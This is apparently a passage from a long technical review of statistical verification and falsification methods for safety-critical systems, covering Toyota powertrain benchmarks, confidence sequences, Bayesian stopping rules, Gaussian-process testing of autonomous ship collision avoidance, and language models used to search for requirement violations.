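$$\mathbf{G}_{(\tau_s,T)}\big((\text{rise}(a)\vee\text{fall}(a))\Rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{(\eta,\zeta)}(|\mu|<\beta)\big)$$

**G** means "always", *a* is the throttle angle, and μ describes how far the air-fuel ratio is from its target. The formula means that if the driver suddenly presses or releases the pedal at any time after start-up, the error must stay below β from η to ζ seconds later. For instance, if η is 1 second and β is 2%, the controller has one second to bring the ratio back to within 2% of its target.

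Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, tested the most complicated of the models. Its delays, look-up tables and strongly non-linear equations make a mathematical proof difficult. They generated C++ code from the model, ran it with random engine speeds and input signals, and checked the key requirements on each run. They concluded that the requirements hold for at least 98% of the possible initial conditions. In their poster of the same name, they limit the probability of an incorrect result to 0.001 and describe these as the first mathematical guarantees for this model. Earlier work on it had used S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool, to look for counterexamples.

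A fixed-length test would need 342 failure-free runs to support such a claim. Wald's test would need 360 passes, plus 156 more for each violation, if 2% is the unacceptable violation rate, 0.1% is the acceptable one and both error rates are 0.001. A few hundred runs are enough for a model whose correctness had been hard to prove, because the claim allows up to 2% of the conditions to violate a requirement. The result doesn't identify those conditions, and the 98% holds only for the distribution from which the testers drew the speeds and signals.

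Researchers can check the stated confidence of such a method by repeating the entire campaign. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) does this for requirements that compare two runs, using the Toyota model among others. Each algorithm ran 100 times per setting, and its verdicts were compared with a near-exact answer, which for the engine came from 100,000 pairs of runs. This tests the confidence level directly, but 100 repetitions can miss a small shortfall. A procedure with a stated confidence of 99% that is right only 97% of the time would still give at least 99 correct verdicts in about one in five such checks.

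### Confidence sequences

Wald's test decides only between the hypotheses the tester chose at the start. A *confidence sequence* gives an upper bound on the violation probability after every run, with at least a 95% chance that all of the bounds are correct at once. The tester can therefore stop for any reason, such as running out of budget, and report the latest bound.

The construction is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the statement "the violation probability is *p*". If the statement is true and the bets are fair, the chance that the stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. A confidence sequence plays this game against every possible *p* at the same time and rules out each value against which the stake has grown 20-fold. In Usama and Qadir's version, the stake after *n* runs with *k* violations is

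$$M_n(p) = \frac{B(1+k,\;1+n-k)}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}$$

where *B* is the beta function. With no violations, this simplifies to 1/((*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ). The factor *n* + 1 is the price of not saying in advance which violation probability to bet on. After 299 failure-free runs the bound is 2.9%, while the fixed-length formula gives 1%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 984 runs.

Usama and Qadir also tried a cheaper, one-sided test, for which the tester has to declare the limit in advance and bets only against that limit. For a limit of 2%, these are the median numbers of runs to certification:

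| True failure rate | Confidence sequence | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 455 | 175 |
| 0.5% | 910 | 385 |
| 1% | 2,340 | 1,070 |
| 1.5% | 10,350 | 5,310 |

With a check after every run instead of every fifth, the confidence sequence needs 451 runs to certify a flawless system and the one-sided test needs 172. No valid procedure could need fewer than about 149, which is also the length of the fixed test, so the one-sided test takes only about 16% more runs than the minimum. Both methods become very slow when the true failure rate is near the 2% limit. At a true rate of 1.5%, the confidence sequence reached no certificate within 20,000 runs in 9% of campaigns. In return, both methods rarely certify a system wrongly. At a true rate of exactly 2%, the confidence sequence did so in 0.05% of campaigns and the one-sided test in 3.3%, compared with 33% for repeated use of the ordinary bound.

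The limit must be declared in advance, but the two researchers had not recorded which of four possible limits they would use. They also had four candidate versions of each update, so they divided the permitted 5% error by 16 when they applied the one-sided test to real updates. A car developer who tests four software versions and releases whichever one passes needs a similar correction, because each version is another chance to get a certificate by luck.

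### Comparing two robot policies

Robotics researchers often want to know which of two control policies succeeds more often. Choosing the number of runs in advance is difficult because the number needed depends on the difference between the success rates, which is unknown. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 80% success at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30 runs per policy. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% takes about 300.

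*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a near-optimal sequential test for this comparison. It notes that Barnard's test, a powerful fixed-length method, offers no direct way to choose the number of runs beforehand. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial credit, so a robot that completes three steps of a four-step task scores higher than one that drops everything at the start. The sequential tests were limited to 1,000 runs each and, on average, reached decisions well before that limit. The evaluation included data from simulators and real robots, and compared a pretrained policy with one trained from scratch on long, difficult tasks. Partial credit could shorten the tests further because each run provides more information than a yes or no.

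The same idea should help in safety testing, where robustness also gives more information than pass or fail. But comparing two policies supports a weaker conclusion than a safety test, because the better policy may still be unsafe.

### Stopping when the belief is strong enough

A Bayesian tester can stop when enough posterior probability lies on one side of the required probability of passing. Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, describe the rule for a uniform prior. After *s* passes and *f* violations, the posterior for the probability of passing is Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1). The tester accepts the system if at least 95% of the posterior lies above the required value and rejects it if at least 95% lies below.

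For a violation limit of 1%, acceptance requires 298 failure-free runs, one fewer than the fixed-length test. But the rejection half of the rule does not work at such a strict limit. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the system's violation probability exceeds 1% is 99% before any testing and still 98% after one pass. Applied literally, the rule would reject every system after its first run, whatever the result. A minimum number of runs or a more sensible prior would prevent this.

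Belzner and Gabor avoided the problem by using a looser limit of 10%. Their example was an agent that follows a ten-move plan on a grid with obstacles. Each move may fail, with a probability the agent knows only from ten observations. When the simulation drew a new failure probability from the agent's posterior for each run, wrong verdicts stayed within the intended 5%. When the simulation used the single best estimate, the agent accepted too many bad plans. They report that the rule needs many runs when the true value is close to the limit.

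Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, use a similar rule for vehicles, with distance driven instead of number of runs and a gamma prior. They put the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States at 530,000 miles. With a flat prior, a car would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash before there was a 95% probability that its own average distance between crashes is longer than that.

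In one of their settings, earlier experience, possibly from simulation, suggests a crash rate half the permitted one, with a variance of 0.1 in units where the limit is 1. This reduces the required distance to about 280,000 miles. Most of the assurance comes from the prior, which already gives a 92% probability that the car meets the target. If earlier experience instead suggests a rate only just below the limit, with moderate uncertainty, the test requires more driving than it would with no prior information.

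### Continuing after a failure

Littlewood and Wright studied what a tester should require after a program fails and its developers repair the fault. Treating the repaired program as new and repeating the original test discards the evidence that the developers produced a faulty program, so this approach is less cautious than it seems. A Bayesian rule can take the earlier failure into account, as in the emergency-braking calculation.

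Morton and colleagues describe two forms of the rule. One requires a strong belief that the failure probability is below the limit. The other requires a high predicted probability that the next *n*₀ demands will all succeed. The difference becomes clear with the reactor protection system, whose limit was one failure in a thousand demands. With a uniform prior, 99% confidence and *n*₀ set to 46, the two forms begin almost level:

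| Failures so far | Total demands, belief about the limit | Total demands, prediction for the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,553 |
| 1 | 6,635 | about 9,130 |
| 2 | about 8,400 | about 13,700 |

If the first failure comes on demand 4,500, the belief rule requires only another 2,135 successes from the repaired program, less than half the original test. The prediction rule requires about 4,630, slightly more than a complete restart. After a first failure, the prediction rule always requires at least as many successes as a restart, as most people would expect of a cautious rule.

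Morton and colleagues also asked when a manufacturer should keep testing despite a bad record. They assigned a reward for demonstrating safety and a penalty for each hazardous event during testing. If a car has already exceeded the permitted rate and the manufacturer plans just one more round, testing is worthwhile at 95% confidence only if the reward is at least 1,800 times the penalty. Expected improvements and a longer horizon can justify continuing at lower ratios. In a simulator, a crash carries almost no penalty, so a developer has little reason to stop testing a bad system, and the statistical rule has to protect against wrongly accepting it.

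### Using only part of a prior

Few assessors can defend a complete prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that conservative Bayesian inference needs only the part they can justify and assumes the worst case for the rest.

Suppose an assessor has confidence φ, based on the design and development process, that the ferry's violation probability is at most 0.1%, and wants to show that it is below 1%. After *n* passes without a violation, the worst prior puts all of φ at exactly 0.1%, where a good system is most likely to have failed by now. It puts the remaining belief only just above 1%, where a bad system is most likely to have survived. The posterior confidence is then

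$$\frac{\varphi\,(0.999)^n}{\varphi\,(0.999)^n + (1-\varphi)(0.99)^n}$$

| Prior confidence φ | Failure-free runs for 95% posterior confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |

At φ = 50%, the answer is the same as in Wald's test. Both calculations compare 0.1% with 1%, and with even prior odds, a likelihood ratio of 19 gives 95% belief.

Such savings make the method attractive for self-driving cars. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that earlier calculations that found the required test distances infeasible ignored all knowledge from before the road tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the required distance feasible if confidence in the car is already fairly high.

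The result depends heavily on that condition. A ferry with a true violation probability of 1% has a 43% chance of completing 83 runs without a violation. An assessor can accept this only because they believed from the start that such a ferry was unlikely. The method is conservative in how it fills the gaps in the assessor's beliefs, but it offers no protection if the 90% itself was too optimistic.

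After a violation, later passes can help in the worst case only if the assessor states a minimum violation probability that even a good ferry would have, as with the monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied. With φ at 50%, acceptance after one violation takes 759 passes if that minimum is 0.01% and 1,210 if it is 0.0001%.

### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Bayes' theorem uses only the observed results, so 298 passes produce the same posterior whether the tester planned that number or stopped on a whim. Many Bayesians conclude that optional stopping is harmless. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported this view with a simulation in 2014. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats and extends that simulation.

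Rouder generated data from two hypotheses, one in which an average was zero and one in which it came from a normal distribution. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the sample size reached 25. Among experiments that ended with given odds, the two hypotheses had produced the data in about that ratio, so the odds were still valid under this stopping rule.

De Heide and Grünwald accept the result but point out that Rouder drew the true values from the same prior that the analysis used. In practice, researchers often choose a prior for convenience. When de Heide and Grünwald examined particular true values instead of the average over the prior, the agreement could fail. They sort common default priors into four types, with problems that range from none to severe. In their view, researchers can fully ignore the stopping rule only if their prior adequately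 expresses their real beliefs, to the point that they would bet on them.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces much of the disagreement to three meanings of "handling" optional stopping. It can mean that the calculation gives the same answer under every stopping rule, that the stated odds are correct on average over the prior, or that the rate of false alarms stays below a limit when the null hypothesis is true. A method can satisfy one of these conditions without the others.

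Usama and Qadir's simulation illustrates the conflict in safety testing. With a uniform prior, the rule "stop when 95% of the belief is below 2%" differs from the repeatedly checked Clopper–Pearson bound by only a single run. If violation probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, at least 95% of the systems certified under this rule would be below the 2% limit. Yet a system at exactly 2% gets a certificate about a third of the time. Developers repair a system until it seems close to passing, rather than submitting one at random from that range, and the Bayesian figure is least reassuring near the limit. A regulator who lets a developer decide when to stop therefore has good reason to ask for the false certification rate as well as the posterior, unless the developer can defend the prior as a description of the systems that come up for approval.

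## Ship collision avoidance: stopping when a Gaussian process predicts no violation

Wald's test treats a run that passes with 200 m to spare the same as one that passes with 2 m to spare. Torben and colleagues (2022) use this difference in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*. They fit a Gaussian process to the robustness values of the completed runs and stop testing when this surrogate model predicts, with a wide margin, that no scenario violates the requirement. They apply the method to a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel.

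The intended verdict is that the system never violates the requirement, so the tester doesn't need an operating distribution. The tester does need an assumption about how smoothly robustness changes from one scenario to the next.

### How the algorithm chooses runs and stops

The campaign begins with a few seed runs chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many equal bands as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each band. With five seed runs for the ferry from the first section, each 18-degree band of course and each 0.8 m/s band of speed would contain one run.

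The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all completed runs, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the robustness at every point of a grid over the parameter space.
2. If μ − 3σ is above zero at every grid point, stop and declare the requirement verified.
3. Otherwise, simulate the scenario where μ − κσ is lowest.
4. If that run has negative robustness, stop and declare the requirement falsified. If no budget remains, stop with an inconclusive result. Otherwise, return to step 1.

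Raising the setting κ (kappa) shifts the runs from scenarios where the model predicts low robustness to scenarios far from any earlier run, where the model is most uncertain.

After the ferry's three runs at 2, 4 and 6 m/s, the model with a length scale of 1 m/s predicts a robustness of 45.3 m at 5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 17.7 m. The lower bound μ − 3σ is therefore −7.8 m, so the ferry is not yet verified. At 3 m/s the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 57.2 m, which gives a lower bound of +4.1 m. With κ = 3, the next run is therefore at about 5 m/s, and it will either reveal a violation or remove most of the uncertainty around that speed.

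### Six campaigns

Torben and colleagues wrote three requirements in signal temporal logic. The vessel had to keep a safe distance, carry out its mission and obey the COLREGs, the international traffic rules for preventing collisions at sea. They tested each requirement once with one varying parameter and once with two:

| Requirement | One parameter | Two parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety distance | Verified in 27 runs | Falsified after 273 runs |
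| Mission | Falsified after 10 runs | Verified in 267 runs |
| Traffic rules | Verified in 27 runs | Falsified after 5 runs |

Finding a violation of the traffic rules after only five runs suggests that such violations filled a sizeable part of the parameter space.

The two mission verdicts appear inconsistent, because any violation in a one-parameter space is also a violation in a larger space that contains it. Both can be right only if the second campaign changed something about the encounter besides letting one more parameter vary.

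A "verified" verdict took 27 runs with one parameter and 267 with two. If a third parameter increased the number tenfold again, the campaign would need about 2,700 runs. Fitting the model would also become slow, since the time to invert the matrix *K* grows with the cube of the number of runs. By contrast, the number of runs in Wald's test doesn't depend on the number of parameters. This is a strong practical reason to settle for a "rarely" claim when an encounter has a dozen parameters.

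### A cleft five scenarios wide

In the two-parameter safety campaign, five of the 2,501 scenarios on a complete grid violated the requirement, and these lay in a narrow valley in the robustness surface.

The guided search took 273 runs to find one. For comparison, the chance that 273 uniform random runs would have hit a violation is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{2501}\right)^{273} \approx 42\%$$

A random search would need about 500 runs on average to find the first violation, and working through the grid in random order would take about 417. The guided search was faster than a typical random one, but a single campaign is weak evidence of an advantage, since a random search would have done as well or better in two attempts out of five. Torben and colleagues conclude that the method finds behaviour that would be difficult to detect manually or by brute force. This is plausible for manual testing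 but less clear for brute force, because the complete grid was only nine times as large as the campaign.

The cleft also affects how much trust the "verified" verdicts deserve. If the 267 runs of the mission campaign had been random draws, finding no violations would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.1% of scenarios violate the requirement. The safety cleft occupied only 0.2% of its grid, and 267 random runs could easily miss a cleft of that size. The stronger conclusion that no scenario violates the requirement therefore depends on the assumption of smoothness.

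The safety campaign also took slightly longer to find its first violation than the mission campaign took to reach "verified". With somewhat different settings, it might well have stopped before finding one and certified a system that could violate the safety distance. Researchers could measure this risk without running new simulations by replaying the campaign from thousands of different seed runs, looking up each result among the 2,501 already stored, and counting how often the algorithm misses the cleft.

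### From each grid point to the whole space

Torben and colleagues define the confidence level as the probability that no scenario anywhere in the parameter space violates the requirement, but their stopping rule checks each grid point separately. If the mean at a point is exactly three standard deviations above zero, the probability of a violation there is 0.135% under the normal distribution. The rule therefore guarantees at least 99.87% confidence at each point, provided the model is right, but the confidence that there is no violation anywhere can be much lower.

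How much lower depends on how many parts of the parameter space vary independently. Neighbouring grid points rise and fall together, so it would be far too pessimistic to treat 2,501 points as 2,501 separate chances of a violation. A rough alternative is to divide the space into cells about as wide as the distance over which one run informs another. The run counts suggest a few dozen such cells for one parameter and a few hundred for two. If every cell is exactly at the limit, the joint confidence is:

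| Roughly independent cells | Chance of a violation somewhere | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | 99.87% |
| 32 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| 200 | 23.7% | 76.3% |

The 23.7% figure is a worst case, and it overstates the risk when most scenarios pass by a large margin. A cell whose predicted mean is five standard deviations above zero has about a 3 in 10 million probability of a violation. If 10 of the 200 cells are at three standard deviations and the other 190 are at five, the chance of a violation somewhere falls to 1.3%.

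However, the algorithm tends to leave the most doubtful cells close to the limit, because it runs simulations where the lower bound is lowest and stops as soon as the last bound rises above zero. The real joint confidence is probably between the two figures, and the tester can calculate it by sampling complete robustness surfaces from the surrogate.

A simpler fix is to require more than three standard deviations. For 99% joint confidence in the worst case, the tester needs about 3.4 standard deviations with 32 cells and 3.9 with 200. In the ferry calculation below, moving from 3 to 3.9 means placing the runs about a fifth closer together, which for two parameters requires roughly 50% more runs, a manageable increase.

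Even a correct joint figure would be a posterior probability, so it would depend on the prior, as the Bayesian rules in the previous section do. The prior here is mainly the kernel and its length scale. The figure would not measure how often repeated campaigns would end in the right verdict about a vessel with a cleft.

### Choosing the length scale

The kernel in this study is a common one called Matérn 5/2. Nakashima (2024), in *A Practical Methodology for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Navigation Systems*, adopts it from Torben and colleagues and gives the formula:

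$$k(r) = s^2\left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}$$

Here *r* is the distance between two scenarios, measured in length scales, with a separate length scale for each parameter. The squared-exponential kernel from the first section assumes that the robustness function is infinitely smooth. This kernel allows a rougher function, but not jumps or sharp corners.

Torben and colleagues suggest that testers first choose the length scale by considering how many simulations they can run. This makes sense for planning a computing budget, since a shorter length scale requires more runs. But it is backwards as a basis for a safety claim, because the length scale should reflect how smoothly the vessel's performance varies across scenarios, which doesn't depend on how much computing time the developer has.

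The ferry shows how much depends on it. Suppose the other vessel's course is fixed, its speed ranges from 2 to 6 m/s, and every run gives a robustness of 40 m. The model has a prior mean of 40 m and a prior standard deviation of 30 m. Then μ − 3σ is positive wherever the standard deviation is below 13.3 m, and this requires runs no more than about 1.3 length scales apart. If the tester spaces the runs evenly and includes both ends of the range, the verdict "verified" takes:

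| Length scale (m/s) | Runs needed | Distance between runs (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.13 |

Suppose the ferry has the failing window from the first section, between 4.6 and 4.7 m/s. None of the five campaigns includes a run in that window, so all five certify the ferry. The longest campaign has runs just outside it, at 4.58 and 4.71 m/s. If it kept the same spacing but started at a random point, it would find the failure about three times in four. The three-run campaign would find it one time in twenty, with a stated confidence just as high.

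Nakashima estimates the length scale from the runs by maximum likelihood, which keeps testers from choosing a value to suit their simulation budget. But the estimate can't reveal a narrow failure region that every run has missed, because the same results could have come from a smooth system. Worse, a series of similar results favours a long length scale, which then justifies stopping early.

Collision avoidance can also easily produce abrupt changes. A controller may steer its ship ahead of another ship or behind it. At some speed of the other ship, the preferred option switches, and the closest distance between the two ships can then jump. No length scale describes such a jump correctly. A short one allows for it but requires many runs everywhere, even where the distance barely changes, so some other methods fit separate local models on either side of a discontinuity.

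### Checking the model's predictions

Torben and colleagues also compared the surrogate's predictions with simulation results, dividing each prediction error by the standard deviation that the model gave for that scenario. If the model's uncertainty is correct, these standardised errors have a standard deviation of 1. The study found values of 0.59 and 0.71, so the errors were generally smaller than the model's uncertainty implied. The most extreme errors occurred at discontinuities.

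This is good evidence that the model was cautious on average, but much weaker evidence for a verdict of "verified", which depends on the worst point in the space. Suppose a model's standardised errors over 2,501 scenarios have a standard deviation of 0.70. If five of those predictions were instead off by five predicted standard deviations each, the overall figure would rise only to 0.73. A narrow region of wrong predictions would therefore barely change the overall figure, and the extreme errors at discontinuities suggest that predictions can fail this way.

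The errors at scenarios where the lower bound was only just above zero would be more informative, as would a separate search for scenarios where the model is too optimistic. Both require new simulations. A complete grid over two parameters provides plenty of them, but anyone who can simulate the complete grid doesn't need a surrogate.

### Turning the traffic rules into numbers

A verdict can't be better than the formula used to calculate robustness. A minimum distance is easy to express as a formula, but the COLREGs use phrases such as "ample time" and "safe distance" and leave seafarers to judge what they mean.

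Torben and colleagues formalised part of these rules. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues work at DNV, a Norwegian company that checks and certifies ships. Their 2025 paper, *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, extends Torben's work to rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17. They draw regions around each ship and measure the distances between the regions.

Rule 17 is the most complicated. It concerns the stand-on vessel, which must hold its course and speed while the other ship gives way. If the other ship does nothing, the stand-on vessel is at some point allowed to act, and later it is required to. Pedersen and colleagues propose boundaries based on the time left until the ships are closest. For example, the stand-on vessel may act at seven minutes and must act at five. The other ship should never come within the two-minute boundary.

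They tried the formulas on one encounter between three ships. The ship under test meets one vessel head-on, which requires a turn to starboard (the right), while another crosses from its port side (the left), which requires it to hold its course. Neither of the other ships takes any evasive action. The researchers scored two ways of handling this, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Rule, with respect to the crossing ship | Turn to starboard | Full circle, then turn to starboard |
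|---|---|---|
| 2 (avoiding immediate danger) | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 8 (action to avoid collision) | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 (crossing) | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| 17 (stand-on vessel) | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The second manoeuvre passes every rule, but two of its scores are so close to zero that slightly larger regions would make them negative. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the regions' size and shape, which they plan to adjust using recorded ship tracks, accident reports and interviews with navigators. The full mark on rule 17 is surprising for a ship that has just steamed in a full circle, and an experienced navigator would probably want to look at that run before accepting the score.

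Such formulas can also make the Gaussian process less reliable, because its Matérn kernel is meant for functions without flat stretches or corners. The DNV scores are clipped at −1 and 1, so a plot of them has flat stretches that end in corners. Joining rules with "and" creates another corner wherever a different rule becomes the limiting one.

### Mapping where a ship can operate

Torben also took part in a later study that applied temporal logic and Gaussian processes to a different kind of controller. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that estimates the current risk from a probabilistic network and an electronic chart, and adjusts the ship's behaviour accordingly. The team verified the system against safety and performance requirements, then compared it with an existing crewed ship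 on two coastal routes and found similar speed and manoeuvring. The comparison checks whether the controller behaves as other seafarers would expect, which the team could not check with temporal logic formulas.

Nakashima uses the surrogate for a more modest purpose, to find the conditions under which a ship can operate safely. In the case study, another vessel appears suddenly because a sensor failed to detect it earlier. The vessel's speed ranges from 8 to 12 knots and its direction from 67.5 to 168.75 degrees relative to the ship under test. The two will collide one nautical mile ahead unless one of them maneuvers. The ship under test must stay at least 100 m away from the other vessel.

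Nakashima makes 200 runs, placed by a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly, at about one run for every 0.3 knots and 7 degrees. The results don't determine where to test next or when to stop. Nakashima then fits the Gaussian process and maps the 0.5th percentile of the predicted distance. The distance shrinks when the other vessel is fast and appears at a small angle. When Nakashima adds a small random error to the perceived angle, several scenarios below 90 degrees break the 100 m limit. Nakashima suggests treating these as outside the ship's permitted operating conditions and having a human supervisor or another fallback take over.

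The 0.5% level is looser than Torben's three standard deviations. If 200 independent cells were all exactly at this limit, the chance of a violation in at least one would be 63%. Nakashima describes the map as a rough estimate of the operating range rather than a rigorous verification. A pointwise limit is adequate for that purpose, because a designer can still use the map to find problem areas if it is wrong in a few places.

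The random perception error also means that the same scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next, so a claim that a scenario is safe has to specify how often it fails. A Gaussian process with a noise term can estimate the average distance in such a scenario, but a scenario with a large average distance can still produce an occasional near miss.

### Other ships that change course

Nakashima criticises Torben and colleagues for ignoring that other vessels can make their own decisions. Two parameters are enough to describe a ship that holds its course, but not one that turns, hesitates and turns back. Each additional decision adds parameters, and a method that needed 267 runs for two parameters soon becomes impractical.

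Researchers who want to include such behaviour have mostly turned to adaptive stress testing, a form of falsification in which a learning algorithm steers the other vessels and is rewarded for causing likely failures. *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* (Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel) applied it to an earlier version of the software of milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry follows a fixed path and avoids collisions only by changing its speed. In thousands of simulations, about 8% ended in failure when the algorithm could control only the simulator's random numbers, and about 9% when it could steer the other vessels directly.

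Most of the failures that the algorithm first found were other vessels ramming the stationary ferry. These counted as collisions under the original definition but were hardly the fault of the ferry's software, so Vatle and colleagues changed the definition to require that the ferry was moving. A rule that stopped testing at the first violation would have ended this campaign with a trivial failure.

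In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a similar algorithm to control two ships at once. Each ship could change course up to five times, by at most 30 degrees, and the reward discouraged abrupt turns to keep the behaviour realistic. After training on 100 traffic situations, the algorithm caused a collision in 68 of them. In some of the other 32, a collision was impossible because the attacking ships were too slow or too far away.

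They then changed the system under test so that it avoided other ships by turning to port instead of starboard. The number of collisions fell from 68 to 19, but the learning algorithm had trained only against the starboard version, so the drop was weak evidence that the port version was safer. After further training against both versions, the algorithm caused collisions in 55 of the 100 situations. Turning to port in a head-on meeting also breaks the traffic rules, so other seafarers would find the port version harder to predict.

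None of these percentages is the probability of a violation in real traffic, because real ships rarely try to collide. A low percentage also can't justify a verdict of "verified", because it may reflect a poor search rather than a good system. The jump from 19 to 55 percent shows how much the search can affect the result. Sitorus and colleagues state that falsification provides no formal proof of correctness. A typical training run takes more than five days on 64 processor cores.

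A Gaussian process can support a claim about every scenario in a space with very few parameters, if the smoothness assumption holds. Stress testing can explore scenarios in which ships manoeuvre freely, but it has no comparable rule for when to stop if it finds no violation.

### Use in certification

DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes a project on a long-line fishing vessel in which one of the company's aims was a tool for large-scale automatic testing in its own classification and certification services. The vessel's simulator runs in DNV's cloud and the control system can run in the manufacturer's cloud, so a tester can make many runs in parallel without seeing the manufacturer's code. Parallel runs are hard to combine with an algorithm that chooses each scenario from the results of all earlier ones, though a tester can choose scenarios in batches and accept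 some wasted runs.

In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, the company's researchers Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) describe determining which simulations, and how many, give satisfactory coverage as a major obstacle. They envisage testing scenarios in order of frequency, from those a ship meets within months towards those it meets once in a hundred years, and stopping when the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a "rarely" criterion, and unlike the Gaussian process rule, it needs the operating distribution.

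They also want human testers to keep a substantial role. A tester would set up and monitor the automatic campaign, spot-check individual runs and add scenarios based on known accidents or weaknesses seen earlier. This could catch a badly written requirement or an odd manoeuvre with a high score. It is less likely to reveal a narrow region of violations that covers one scenario in 500, since a tester would have to hit it by luck or recognise what causes it.

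Vasanthan and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict how a software update will affect a complex system, and that current European rules on marine equipment don't explicitly require new software tests after a change. The tester can use the old version's robustness map to choose where to look first, but needs new runs to declare the updated version "verified".

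## Failed searches for a violation: a confidence score from the search's own data

The ship algorithm runs some simulations where its model is uncertain, because it must be able to support a verdict of "verified". Ordinary falsification only looks for a violation, and it ends when a run has negative robustness or the budget is spent. If the budget runs out first, the tester has perhaps 1,500 passing runs and no verdict, and cannot tell whether no violation exists or the search missed one.

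Zhang and Arcaini (2021), in *Gaussian Process-Based Confidence Estimation for Hybrid System Falsification*, use the data from a failed search to calculate a score between 0 and 100% for how likely it is that there was no violation to find. Such a score is needed because good searches often miss violations that exist.

### How often searches miss

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify models combining continuous physics with digital control. In its falsification category, each tool searches for a violation of each requirement ten times, because most of the algorithms make random choices. Each search may normally use up to 1,500 simulations. The organisers count the successful searches and average the number of simulations over only those searches, so a tool can look fast even if it succeeds quickly once and fails the other nine times.

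They also check the reported violations independently, but nobody can check a failed search this way. In the latest edition, the checker rejected some inputs because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees, which the rules don't allow. The real angle was slightly smaller, but the file format had rounded it up.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools and declares no winner. The results show that a failed search can be weak evidence that no violation exists. One requirement concerns the gap between the last two of five cars driving in a line. At any time in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 must begin within the next 30 seconds. Random search found no violation in ten attempts, which totalled 15,000 runs. CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning, found one in eight of ten attempts,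 after 44 runs on average.

The random runs still support the claim that violations are rare. The fixed-length formula gives 95% confidence that less than 0.02% of randomly drawn inputs violate the requirement.

Sometimes every tool tried misses a violation that exists. In 2026, none of the tools that reported results for a steam condenser found a violation of its requirement. A tool called FReaK, which didn't take part that year, had found one in all ten of its attempts in 2025, in an average of 45 runs.

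The format of the inputs also affects whether a search finds a violation. Another requirement forbids a car's automatic transmission from leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it. Random search found a violation in one attempt out of ten when participants could choose the shape of the throttle and brake signals. It succeeded every time, in about 20 runs, when the signals had to be constant over fixed intervals.

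The format of the input signal can make a violation impossible to find. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) give a toy example in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*. To cause the violation, the input must jump from a low to a high value between 0.51 and 0.55 seconds into a one-second run. A signal made of ten or fewer equally long constant pieces can't do this, so no number of runs in that format would find the violation. Their search therefore varies the times of the changes as well as the values.

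### Language models as searchers

Two of the newest tools use a language model to propose the inputs. In the competition, GLLMPro used OpenAI's GPT-5 to test the requirement that the car with the automatic transmission stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. It found a violation on its first run in all ten attempts, while random search never found one.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows why this requirement is hard for random search and easy for a language model. Each input has seven throttle values and three brake values. Full throttle for the first three values and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, so the requirement holds with a robustness of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which violates the requirement by 0.2. To find a violation, a random search would have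 to draw almost full throttle and almost no braking at several points at once, whereas a language model can start with such an input after reading the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed".

LLM-Falsifier gives a language model the requirement, the signal names and the ten most recent runs, including the moment that determined each run's robustness. Given only the numbers, a small model needed 25 runs on average to find a violation of the speed requirement and failed in one attempt out of ten. With the names and the requirement restored, it needed 1.4 runs on average and never failed.

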